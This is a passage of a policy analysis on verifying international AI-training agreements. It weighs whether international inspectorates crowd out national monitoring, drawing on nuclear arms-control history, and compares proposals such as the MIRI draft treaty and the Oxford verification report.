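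Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on how strong this effect is, and that small changes in the assumptions lead to very different results. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. If the guards otherwise act independently, the combined figures are:

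| Number of guards | Subtracting 15 points each time | Multiplying by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

One national agency and one inspectorate resemble the row with two guards, where the choice of assumption hardly matters and the second guard helps either way. Reduced effort would be more worrying if an agreement had dozens of agencies watching the same sites, each assuming the others were paying attention.

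Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when slackening cancels the benefit of an extra monitor. Several people look independently for the same error, and all of them suffer if everyone misses it. Each chooses a probability α of missing it, and a lower α takes more effort. With n monitors, each settles where:

P × α^(n−1) × B = −c′(α)

P is the chance that there is an error, B is the loss to each monitor if nobody finds it, and c(α) is the cost of effort. The left side is the benefit of being slightly more careful, and the right side is the cost. An extra monitor reduces the benefit, because someone else will probably catch the error, so each monitor is a little less careful.

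How much the monitors relax depends on how the cost of effort rises as α, the share of errors each one misses, falls. Suppose a single monitor would miss one error in eight. If effort costs k(1/α − 1), where k is a constant, adding a second monitor leads each to miss one in four, and together they miss one in sixteen. If effort costs −k ln α, each misses about 35 per cent and together they still miss one in eight, so the second monitor adds nothing. With some other cost curves, adding a second monitor would increase the share of errors missed.

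Cheng assumes that any monitor could find the error alone. That assumption fits declared data centres but not hidden ones, where inspectors cannot act until somebody suspects the site. Bunn also describes a case in which extra colleagues could increase effort. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and Bunn thought they would be more likely to fight if there were enough of them to win. Analysts might likewise search harder for hidden data centres if they knew inspectors could follow up on what they found.

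Shared mistakes may be a greater danger than shirking. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security force based on Sagan's ideas. Shirking made the force less efficient, but extra guards became counterproductive because of "common-mode error", a single fault that defeats the whole system. The fault in the model was infiltration by terrorists, which was easier in a larger force. In AI monitoring, the fault might be a wrong chip count. If inspectors miscounted the chips in one large data hall and every national agency used that count to correct its estimates for other sites, all the agencies would be wrong in the same direction.

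### Budget cuts

A legislature may cut funding for national monitoring even if the analysts work as hard as ever. Once an international inspectorate exists, politicians can simply argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay twice for the same information. That argument would be strongest after several years without a detected violation. But such a period could mean either that states were complying or that nobody was finding their violations, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

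Specialists would be easier to cut than satellites, because a government might not see why it needs six people who understand data-centre cooling. A very small budget cut could remove most of its ability to monitor AI training.

### Why states might keep monitoring

Governments that don't trust an inspectorate have a reason to keep their own analysts. In the declared-site example, suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the host has bribed, blocked or deceived the inspectors so thoroughly that they will find nothing. Extra national effort then adds 0.028 instead of 0.01. This is nearly three times as much, but still far less than the 0.10 the same effort would add without inspectors.

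Olson and Zeckhauser reach a similar conclusion about alliances. Allies that suspect one another keep larger forces in case they later come into conflict, so an alliance with poor relations may have a smaller shortage of troops than a friendly one. An AI agreement would include open rivals, whose suspicions would be even stronger.

They also point out that countries pay for forces that bring them some purely national benefit. Portugal spent 7.7 per cent of its national product on defence in 1964, more than any other NATO member except the United States, while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Intelligence about AI has national uses too. An agency that estimates how many chips China has can help the armed forces plan, show whether export controls are working and tell ministers how far ahead Chinese developers are. A government would want to know these things with or without a treaty.

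States would also need experts to interpret the inspectorate's reports. If inspectors said they could account for 95 per cent of a site's chip-hours, someone in each capital would have to judge whether the other 5 per cent mattered. Countries with data centres would need people to escort inspectors and protect secrets as well. This work would keep some expertise in government, but not necessarily the skills needed to find a data centre in a satellite image.

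These reasons apply mainly to large powers. A small country such as Luxembourg has much less military use for intelligence about AI, and may trust an international body more than it trusts the United States or China. Small countries, which have the least capacity, would therefore also have the least reason to build it.

### The American test-ban pledges

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground in 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff feared the treaty would produce "euphoria" and lead the country to let down its guard, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia 2009), a report for the US Congress. They supported the treaty only on condition of four "safeguards", measures the United States would take on its own to protect itself. Three concerned testing and weapons laboratories. The fourth was to improve, "within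 feasible and practical limits", the country's ability to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

President Kennedy gave Senate leaders his assurances in a letter of 10 September 1963. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The monitoring pledge came with a plan. In a top-secret annex to *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*, Roswell Gilpatric told the Senate Armed Services Committee how the government might expand its detection network. For underground explosions, the proposal was to replace old equipment sooner, install three more high-quality seismic stations, bring in an existing research station and build a simpler new one. This would roughly halve the size of the smallest explosion the network could detect.

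The treaty allowed underground tests, so these upgrades were mostly for learning about the Soviet weapons programme. Gilpatric explained that the Soviet Union would probably test more underground and that the United States needed better intelligence on the number and yield of these tests. The pledge was easier to keep because the same seismic stations served a military purpose.

In one of the four pledges, the government promised in 1963 to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. President Ford weakened this to a "basic capability" in 1976, and in 1993 Congress prohibited spending on it. According to Medalia, maintaining the capability was costly, and underground tests had made it less important. The monitoring pledge survived, and in 1990 the Senate split it into one pledge on detecting nuclear explosions and one on intelligence. A promise to maintain a capability may therefore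 last only as long as the government has some other use for that capability.

The 1995 pledges are a closer parallel to AI because they accompanied plans for a complete test ban with international monitoring. In *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995), President Clinton said that new safeguards would define the conditions on which the United States would join. He admitted that existing systems would not reliably detect very small explosions and promised research to improve them. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists includes both this research and continued development of a broad range of intelligence capabilities.

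In 1999 the Senate added a version of these conditions to its resolution on the treaty and made them binding on the president, but voted the treaty down. The United States has still not ratified it, so the pledges have not been fully tested alongside international inspections. Opponents of the treaty argued that the government had not properly carried out the safeguards it already had.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its international sensor network is operating, and the US Air Force still runs its own detection system alongside it. At least one great power has therefore kept national monitoring for decades while an international body did similar work. This example is weak evidence about what other states would do, because the United States has unusually large resources and wants the information for military reasons.

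### After inspections end

National capacity matters most if inspectors have to leave. American intelligence could evidently still find a banned missile years after inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun flight tests of the missile in the late 2000s, and the US government publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014.

It is hard to learn more than that from the case. The delay before the accusation might reflect slow detection, doubts about the evidence or a preference for quiet diplomacy. American monitors also stayed at the Votkinsk missile factory until 2009 under START I, so their experience there was still useful after 2001.

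New START is a clearer case of losing information. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The US State Department then said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit on deployed warheads throughout 2024. American satellites could still count missiles but could not do what inspectors had done, and even a well-funded national agency might have been unable to fill that gap.

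The treaty expired in February 2026. Neither government appears to have published its monitoring spending since then, and less than a year is too short to judge whether either has strengthened its own capacity in response.

Expertise can also erode when arms control ends. Mayhew and colleagues warn that future negotiators may be less capable because arms control has made little progress in recent years. Their project brought together 25 officials and experts for three days of training, including a simulated negotiation over how to verify nuclear warheads. If such skills fade when there are no agreements to work on, some of the decline that people might blame on inspectors would have happened anyway.

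### What budgets can show

No public budget data appear to isolate the effect of inspection on national monitoring. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by the US Congress's former research agency, explains why such figures are hard to produce. Spending on national technical means is mostly secret, and a satellite rarely serves arms control alone, so someone would have to decide what share of its cost to count.

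The study gives figures only for technology for inspections and other cooperative monitoring. In fiscal year 1990, the Department of Energy spent about $130 million and the Defense Nuclear Agency, whose budget rose to about $107 million in 1991 with a proposed fall to $83 million in 1992, spent about $35 million. Inspection agreements thus brought at least part of the American government more money for verification.

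Most of that work was for agreements in which the United States would send its own inspectors. They were national staff and brought their experience home, whereas an international inspectorate might recruit experts away from governments. But the 1990 total also included $14.5 million from the US Army for the planned Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have international inspectors. The work it funded included trial inspections and studies of how states might cheat. Preparing for a multilateral treaty can therefore create national work too, at least before the treaty takes effect.

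Twenty-seven years after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions above ground, the Department of Energy spent about $43 million on satellite instruments to detect them. The government was clearly still interested in monitoring for them. It is unclear from this figure whether spending had risen or fallen since 1963, or how much of it was due to the pledge.

Budgets can also shrink for reasons unrelated to inspection. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's outside research budget had fallen to less than $500,000 a year by the end of the 1980s, although the United States had relied almost entirely on its own intelligence to check arms control agreements for most of the period since the agency's creation in 1961. A fall in national spending after an AI treaty would not, by itself, show that inspection had caused it.

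A better test would compare each country's capacity before and after inspections began, measured by the number of people who monitor foreign AI training rather than by the cost of satellites. Governments could start collecting those numbers now, although they would probably keep them secret.

### How much capacity there is to lose

Government bodies that test AI models are still small. In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has $15 million a year and that Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million. By their account, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

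These bodies mostly test models and do not watch foreign data centres, so their budgets are a poor measure of what intelligence agencies can do. But they employ some of the few officials who would understand a training record. A senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 a year. At that salary, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 30 people, with nothing left for computing. An inspectorate the size of Shavit's, paying the same salary, could easily hire away a large part of that staff.

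Lee and Hedlin say that China's government has broad authority over technology companies but no central body that specialises in AI safety. Many of the country's most experienced experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or records.

For most governments, the greater danger may be never building monitoring capacity, rather than losing it. An inspectorate could add to this danger by giving them an excuse to wait. But it could also help them build capacity by training their officials and giving them data to practise on, which a rival's intelligence agency is unlikely to do.

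### Requests that need a state's own evidence

A treaty can make national monitoring useful by requiring a government to present evidence before it can request an inspection. The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both do this in some form. Under such a rule, as in the undeclared-site example, inspectors can prove a violation but depend on someone else to suspect it.

Letting inspectors act only on states' requests gives states a stronger incentive to search for secret sites, but it catches fewer violators. Suppose the inspectorate could also search for sites itself and had an independent 0.5 chance of suspecting the right one. The chance of proof would rise from 0.48 to 0.64. But raising the state's own chance of suspicion from 0.6 to 0.7 would then add only 0.04 to the chance of proof, half as much as without the inspectorate's search.

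Limiting what inspectors know in order to preserve work for national analysts would make little sense. A reasonable compromise would let either a state or the inspectorate start an inspection. Small countries could also submit joint evidence, so that five governments, for example, could share a team of analysts instead of each paying for its own or having none.

### National commitments

States could promise to maintain their monitoring capacity, as the United States did in 1963 and 1995. The American record suggests such promises need to be specific. A phrase like "within feasible and practical limits" allows almost any budget, and a government can keep funding a programme that no longer works well.

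A performance target would be harder to evade. Gilpatric described the network's abilities by the explosions it could identify with a given probability, such as three chances in four. An AI equivalent might be a three-in-four chance of finding a new 10-megawatt data centre within two months. A violator who wanted a three-in-four chance of escaping detection would build a considerably smaller one, so the target has to be stricter than the limit a government cares about.

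Governments would also have to test whether they met the target. Bunn recommends testing guards with mock attacks, as American nuclear sites already do. An intelligence agency could similarly give its analysts a list of industrial buildings and check whether they found the AI data centres among them. Repeating the test every year would reveal a decline in skill long before a real violation did. Governments would also not have to rely on budgets, which are poor evidence of skill.

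Foreign governments could not easily verify that a state had kept such a promise, because the results would be secret. The commitment would have to depend on domestic law and on legislators with access to the results.

### Shared raw data

National analysts have work to do if an inspectorate shares its measurements, but not if it announces only whether a state has complied. The test-ban organisation sends its sensor data to members, and many of them have set up national data centres to study it. International monitoring has therefore created new expertise in some countries.

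Sharing data from AI inspections would be harder, because chip counts and power readings reveal secrets that seismic readings do not. The inspectorate could release the data after a delay, or remove the names of sites and companies. It could also publish practice data from data centres whose owners had agreed to take part, so that analysts could improve their methods without learning about a rival's military computing.

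Shared data would not stop free-riding, since a government could still leave the analysis to others. If every government used the same data, a single mistake in it could mislead them all. States would need some independent sources, such as their own satellite images, to have a chance of noticing the inspectorate's mistakes.

### Rewards for good national records

The IAEA has a rule that encourages states to keep their own accounts of nuclear material. Its standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons requires each one to maintain a national accounting system, and the agency considers how effective that system is when it decides how often and how intensively to inspect. The criteria include whether the system is independent of nuclear plant operators, whether reports arrive promptly and whether they match what inspectors find. The agency still has to make its own measurements.

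An AI agreement could similarly offer fewer routine inspections to countries with a reliable national register of chips. This would save the inspectorate money and give companies a reason to support good record-keeping. Officials would also learn what normal data-centre records look like.

The reward for keeping a good register must not be too generous, though. In the earlier sampling example, checking 380 chips at a site with 100,000 H100s gave a 95 per cent chance of finding one used in a secret run of 10^25 FLOP. Halving the checks would lower that chance to 78 per cent. This might be acceptable if the main worry were a company hiding a run from its regulator, but a government planning its own secret run could keep an excellent register in order to get fewer checks.

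The rule also strengthens domestic supervision but not the monitoring of other countries. A government could qualify for fewer inspections by keeping excellent records of its own chips and still have nobody who could find a rival's hidden data centre.

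## How proposed AI regimes divide the work

The most detailed draft treaty on AI training would have American and Chinese officials do much of the inspecting, coordinated by an international body. Other proposals rely on software that both sides have checked, on an independent inspectorate or on national regulators, or use no inspectors at all. The proposals differ in how much a state would learn that it could not find out alone, and in whether it would still need its own analysts.

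*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early attempt to classify the options, sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, need its permission, or depend on special rules for hardware. The methods that need no access are roughly those a state can use alone, and an agreement would add the rest. The classification does not cover institutions, so it would not distinguish between two treaties that used the same inspection technique but could give the results to very different people.

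### What MIRI's draft would ban and register

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and its limits on training are strict:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
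- Smaller runs need neither.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when the draft was written, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal under it. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the main limit. Many of these are already public, so a treaty could not stop people from using them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

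States would have to register every cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a list of locations, serial numbers and network links. They would then update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed, so an operator could not explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it.

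On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about five years at the slower speed per chip assumed earlier. One unregistered cluster is therefore a poor way to break the main limit. But 625 groups of 16 would contain 10,000 chips, and none of the groups would have to be registered. The draft forbids owners from linking such groups or rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring, but someone would have to detect the violation.

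Satellites would be little help in finding small clusters, and Scher and colleagues do not list them as useful for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer. To find the smallest clusters, foreign governments would depend mostly on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. The lower a treaty sets its limit on cluster size, the more it needs national agencies that are good at gathering this kind of information, and a government with excellent satellites may not have them.

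The treaty text allows 120 days for registering every cluster, but the schedule in an appendix runs into the second year for the smallest ones. That schedule has a rationale, because it would register clusters of most sizes before they could finish a forbidden run. For example, 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but should be registered by day 100.

### Who would inspect under MIRI's draft

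Registered sites would have to accept continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If the treaty's technical body could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The operator would therefore have a good reason to make checking easy. More sensitive sites could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks.

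For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the training code used only methods on an approved list. A French company that wanted to train a fairly small model would therefore need permission from both countries and would have to show both how it planned to train the model.

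The draft has conflicting rules about what happens to the information. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training. One article requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, while under another, states cannot get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A company would want to know which rule takes priority before handing over a model.

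Scher and colleagues would give the technical body its own staff and a director-general, but centralise only what they think must be centralised. The United States and China would interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. As the first members of the executive council, they would also pay for the regular budget, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. This arrangement looks more like two countries inspecting each other and everyone else than like the IAEA.

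Under the draft, the United States and China would each receive chip counts, power readings and training records from the other's declared sites, which their satellites could not provide. The draft gives other countries no clear right to the same data. The council would choose which of them could join its discussions and see sensitive information. The inspectorate might therefore be of little use to small states without satellites, which could benefit the most from having one.

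### National monitoring in MIRI's draft

The technical body would get its leads mainly from governments. It would not have an intelligence service, because Scher and colleagues considered a self-sufficient one unprecedented and unnecessary. A challenge inspection could start with a state's request or with the body's own analysis of the information it had received.

Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, far more than the three or seven that the superpowers argued over in 1963. A request must be based on "credible information", which the draft does not define, so the council could reject a request by calling the evidence weak. The United States or China could block an inspection without giving a reason.

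The draft's provisions on national technical means copy the ABM Treaty's bans on interference and concealment and its reference to international law. But they drop the exception for existing practices and define national technical means to include cyber and signals collection as well as satellites. Under this wording, a state could accuse a company of illegal concealment for encrypting its messages, or of "interference" for removing foreign hackers from a laboratory's network. The reference to international law probably rules out the second complaint, but if so, it is unclear what kind of cyber collection the draft is meant to protect.

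The draft also tries to encourage whistleblowers by offering them and their families asylum and voiding any contract that would stop them from reporting a violation. For the smallest clusters, these provisions may matter more than the protection for satellites.

Under the draft, the United States and China must each run an independent verification effort based on their intelligence services. This addresses the worry that inspection will displace national monitoring, but only for those two countries. The draft sets no budget, staffing level or performance test for these efforts. Scher and colleagues decided not to require other states to monitor anyone, because they expect governments that understand the danger of superintelligence to do so anyway.

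That expectation is reasonable for the two great powers, and the voting rules strengthen it. The council decides by consensus, so it could not find that the United States or China had broken the treaty unless the accused country agreed. Each power would therefore need its own evidence to convince allies or justify sanctions. A smaller country has no such role. It would not contribute to the budget, might not see the data, and could leave the monitoring to others, as the theory of collective goods predicts.

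States could also need their own monitoring if a member left. The draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its registered clusters before it leaves. After that, inspectors would presumably lose access, and other governments would have to watch for any attempt to rebuild.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once, and sketch one possible path in six stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would begin national monitoring of chips and AI research and share some of their findings. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels, exchange annual confidential reports on important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles those communication channels. The two governments would not test ways of checking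 what chips are doing until the third stage.

### Software that both sides have checked

The 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is about how states could verify many kinds of agreement, and it takes no position on whether an international institution should be in charge. It notes that such institutions are most valuable when three or more states have complicated arrangements to manage.

The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including that developers will be able to split training between many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. Under those conditions, national means can still show roughly how much computing and power capacity a country is building. But Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and espionage could give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of everything a rival's data centres compute. They think national monitoring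 is valuable mainly because it makes leaving a site off a declaration risky.

Checks on declared sites would take place in a jointly built and guarded data centre, preferably in a neutral country, where neither side would see the other's records or tests. If the automated result was unclear, a human assessor could look at agreed parts of the records and send out a one-bit answer, either compliant or not compliant. The assessor might then be banned from working for AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, although the report describes this as unworkable in most situations.

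This design would supply evidence of what the chips have computed, which outside monitoring most lacks. It would still need some national experts, because each side would have to examine the other's hardware and code. Harack and colleagues advise governments to develop their own tests and keep parts of them secret. A country without such experts would have to trust another party's examination. The one-bit answers would not improve national estimates of a rival's computing capacity.

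One of the report's more speculative ideas could make national monitoring harder. Both sides would inspect and seal a small data centre in a shipping container. The owner could then move it to a secret location to protect military AI from attack, while sensors inside continued to report. Harack and colleagues worry that a rival might locate the container by causing a minor earthquake and timing the sensors' reaction.

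Another problem is that an analyst who found AI chips in an unknown container could not easily tell whether the container was a declared one that its owner was entitled to hide. MIRI's draft instead calls for gathering chips at known sites, for example ones within 12 hours of an international airport.

| | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Oxford report (Harack and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What states ban or declare | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP; declaration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Depends on the agreement |
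| Who inspects | Mostly American and Chinese officials, coordinated by a technical body | The other side, largely through agreed software and hardware; no position on an international body |
| What triggers a closer look | Credible information about a suspected site | An unclear automated result or a challenge from the other side |
| Who sees raw data | The technical body, the United States and China | Ideally only the inspected state |
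| Role of national means | Finding violations, with legal protection | Checking that declarations are complete |
| Use of state intelligence | States may give it to the technical body | States may use it to check declarations |
| Who judges compliance | A council that starts with the United States and China and decides by consensus | The states themselves |

### Layers, inspectorates and secretariats

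Baker and colleagues' 2025 working paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Independence is valuable because an employee could still expose a state that had learned to fake a power reading.

Some of the six layers are more useful than others for finding secret sites. The technical layers mostly need chips that someone has already located and equipped, while the layers that depend on people could also reveal an undeclared data centre. These would work whether an informant went to an inspectorate or to a foreign intelligence agency, so they would support national monitoring as well as inspection.

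Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala, who favour international inspectors for a multilateral AI treaty, come closer to proposing a true multilateral inspectorate. If all members could read the findings, this design would most help states with weak intelligence capabilities. Those states would also have the least reason to develop their own monitoring, unless the treaty gave them data to analyse or required evidence to request a challenge inspection. The treaty could also protect national technical means, as the test-ban treaty does.

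Daley's 2026 paper describes a possible bilateral secretariat for the United States and China. Free-riding would be a small problem because neither country could rely on others to do the monitoring, and each would probably keep its own analysts to check the secretariat's work. Auditing what monitors collect, as Daley proposes, might also make each country willing to show more. But a third country would learn only what the two governments chose to tell it, and its data centres would be outside the agreement.

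### Starting with national regulators

In what Harack and colleagues call indirect verification, an international organisation checks whether, and how completely, each country has put agreed standards into its own law, while foreign inspectors do not examine data centres themselves. Civil aviation, shipping and finance already have arrangements of this kind. Governments can also send experts to review one another's systems, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

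A state under inspection will probably prefer to work through its own regulator, which can keep the most valuable secrets away from foreigners. A state doing the checking will probably prefer direct access, especially when it suspects the inspected state's government itself, because direct access gives more reliable information.

Several recent proposals give national regulation a large role. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines national regulation with international institutions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, in which developers notify their host government before a large run, could work similarly.

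National AI safety institutes could become the intermediaries. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024, but China was not a founding member. Cooperation between the institutes would not by itself show whether a country had a secret data centre.

A network of experts who review other countries' systems would reveal little about a determined violator. But it might do more than any other approach to build expertise in countries that have none, because the experts take their experience home. More governments could then have staff who can understand an inspectorate's report.

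### Deterrence without inspectors

States could also rely on their own intelligence services and threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang develop this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state seemed to be using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, for instance by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The three call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

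Deterrence by threat of sabotage gives a great power a stronger incentive to invest in its own monitoring than any other arrangement does, because the threat is not credible if secret projects can't be found. But making the threat does not help it learn what its rivals are doing. If Harack and colleagues are right about the limits of espionage, a government would often have to act without knowing what a rival's data centre was computing, and could miss a dangerous run or attack a harmless business.

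A training run at a large site might take only days, and sabotage would achieve much less once the run had finished, so governments might feel pressure to act on weak evidence. Small states would face this danger with little influence over it, since few of them could detect a foreign project or credibly threaten one.

MIRI's draft allows both deterrence and inspection, but sets short deadlines for resolving disputes so that states might wait for a ruling before attacking. Scher and colleagues also point out that chips are easier to disable once they are in a few declared places. A register of clusters is therefore also a list of targets, which may make governments reluctant to fill it in honestly.

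### The search for hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, dividing the problem into preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under control and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that the proposals pay most attention to monitored sites.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would require a licence above 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. Both would also regulate clusters by speed, starting at 10^17 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^18 in *Keep the Future Human*, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s running at full rated speed.

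The table shows how many types of measure each proposal includes, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A dash means they found no such limit.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Smallest regulated cluster (H100-equivalents) | Challenge inspections | Measures for monitored sites (out of 15) | Measures for hidden sites (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | More than 16 | Yes | 11 | 6 |
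| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 | No | 5 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 | No | 5 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | – | – | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | – | – | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | – | – | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Scher and Thiergart | – | – | Yes | 11 | 7 |

Together the proposals contain 56 entries for monitored sites and 30 for hidden ones, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But the proposals include about 47 per cent of the possible entries in each group. Much of the difference therefore comes from the number of types of measure, 15 for monitored sites and 8 for hidden ones, which depends partly on how Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the measures.

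Some of their classifications are also debatable. They count challenge inspections as a measure for monitored sites, although inspectors would use them at suspected hidden sites. Reclassifying them would raise the share for hidden sites to 50 per cent and lower the share for monitored sites to 45. They also do not credit MIRI's draft with signals intelligence, although the draft includes it in its definition of national technical means.

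The clearest gap is that the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre have no entries for finding hidden capacity. This may be a smaller problem for Aguirre's proposal, because a secret site would need to be very large to exceed 10^27 FLOP in a reasonable time. It is more serious for Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, because a much smaller site could exceed its limit within a month. Only the proposal by Wasil and colleagues has more entries for hidden sites than for monitored ones.

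The number of measures does not show how well they work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute threshold falls, but they do not conclude that most research money should go to that problem, because progress on it may be harder than on the others. Their comparison does not cover who would run the inspections, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation.

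Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Any chips that the search missed would age and break down. This argument could encourage governments to cut national monitoring. A finance ministry might conclude that it could fund a large search for a year or two and then dismiss the analysts.

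Ending the search for hidden chips to save resources would be risky. Tracking could fail, and a declared chip could disappear during transport. Better algorithms could also make an old hidden cluster more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as training. If that rate held for three years, 1,000 hidden H100s could do what would have taken 27,000 when the search ended.
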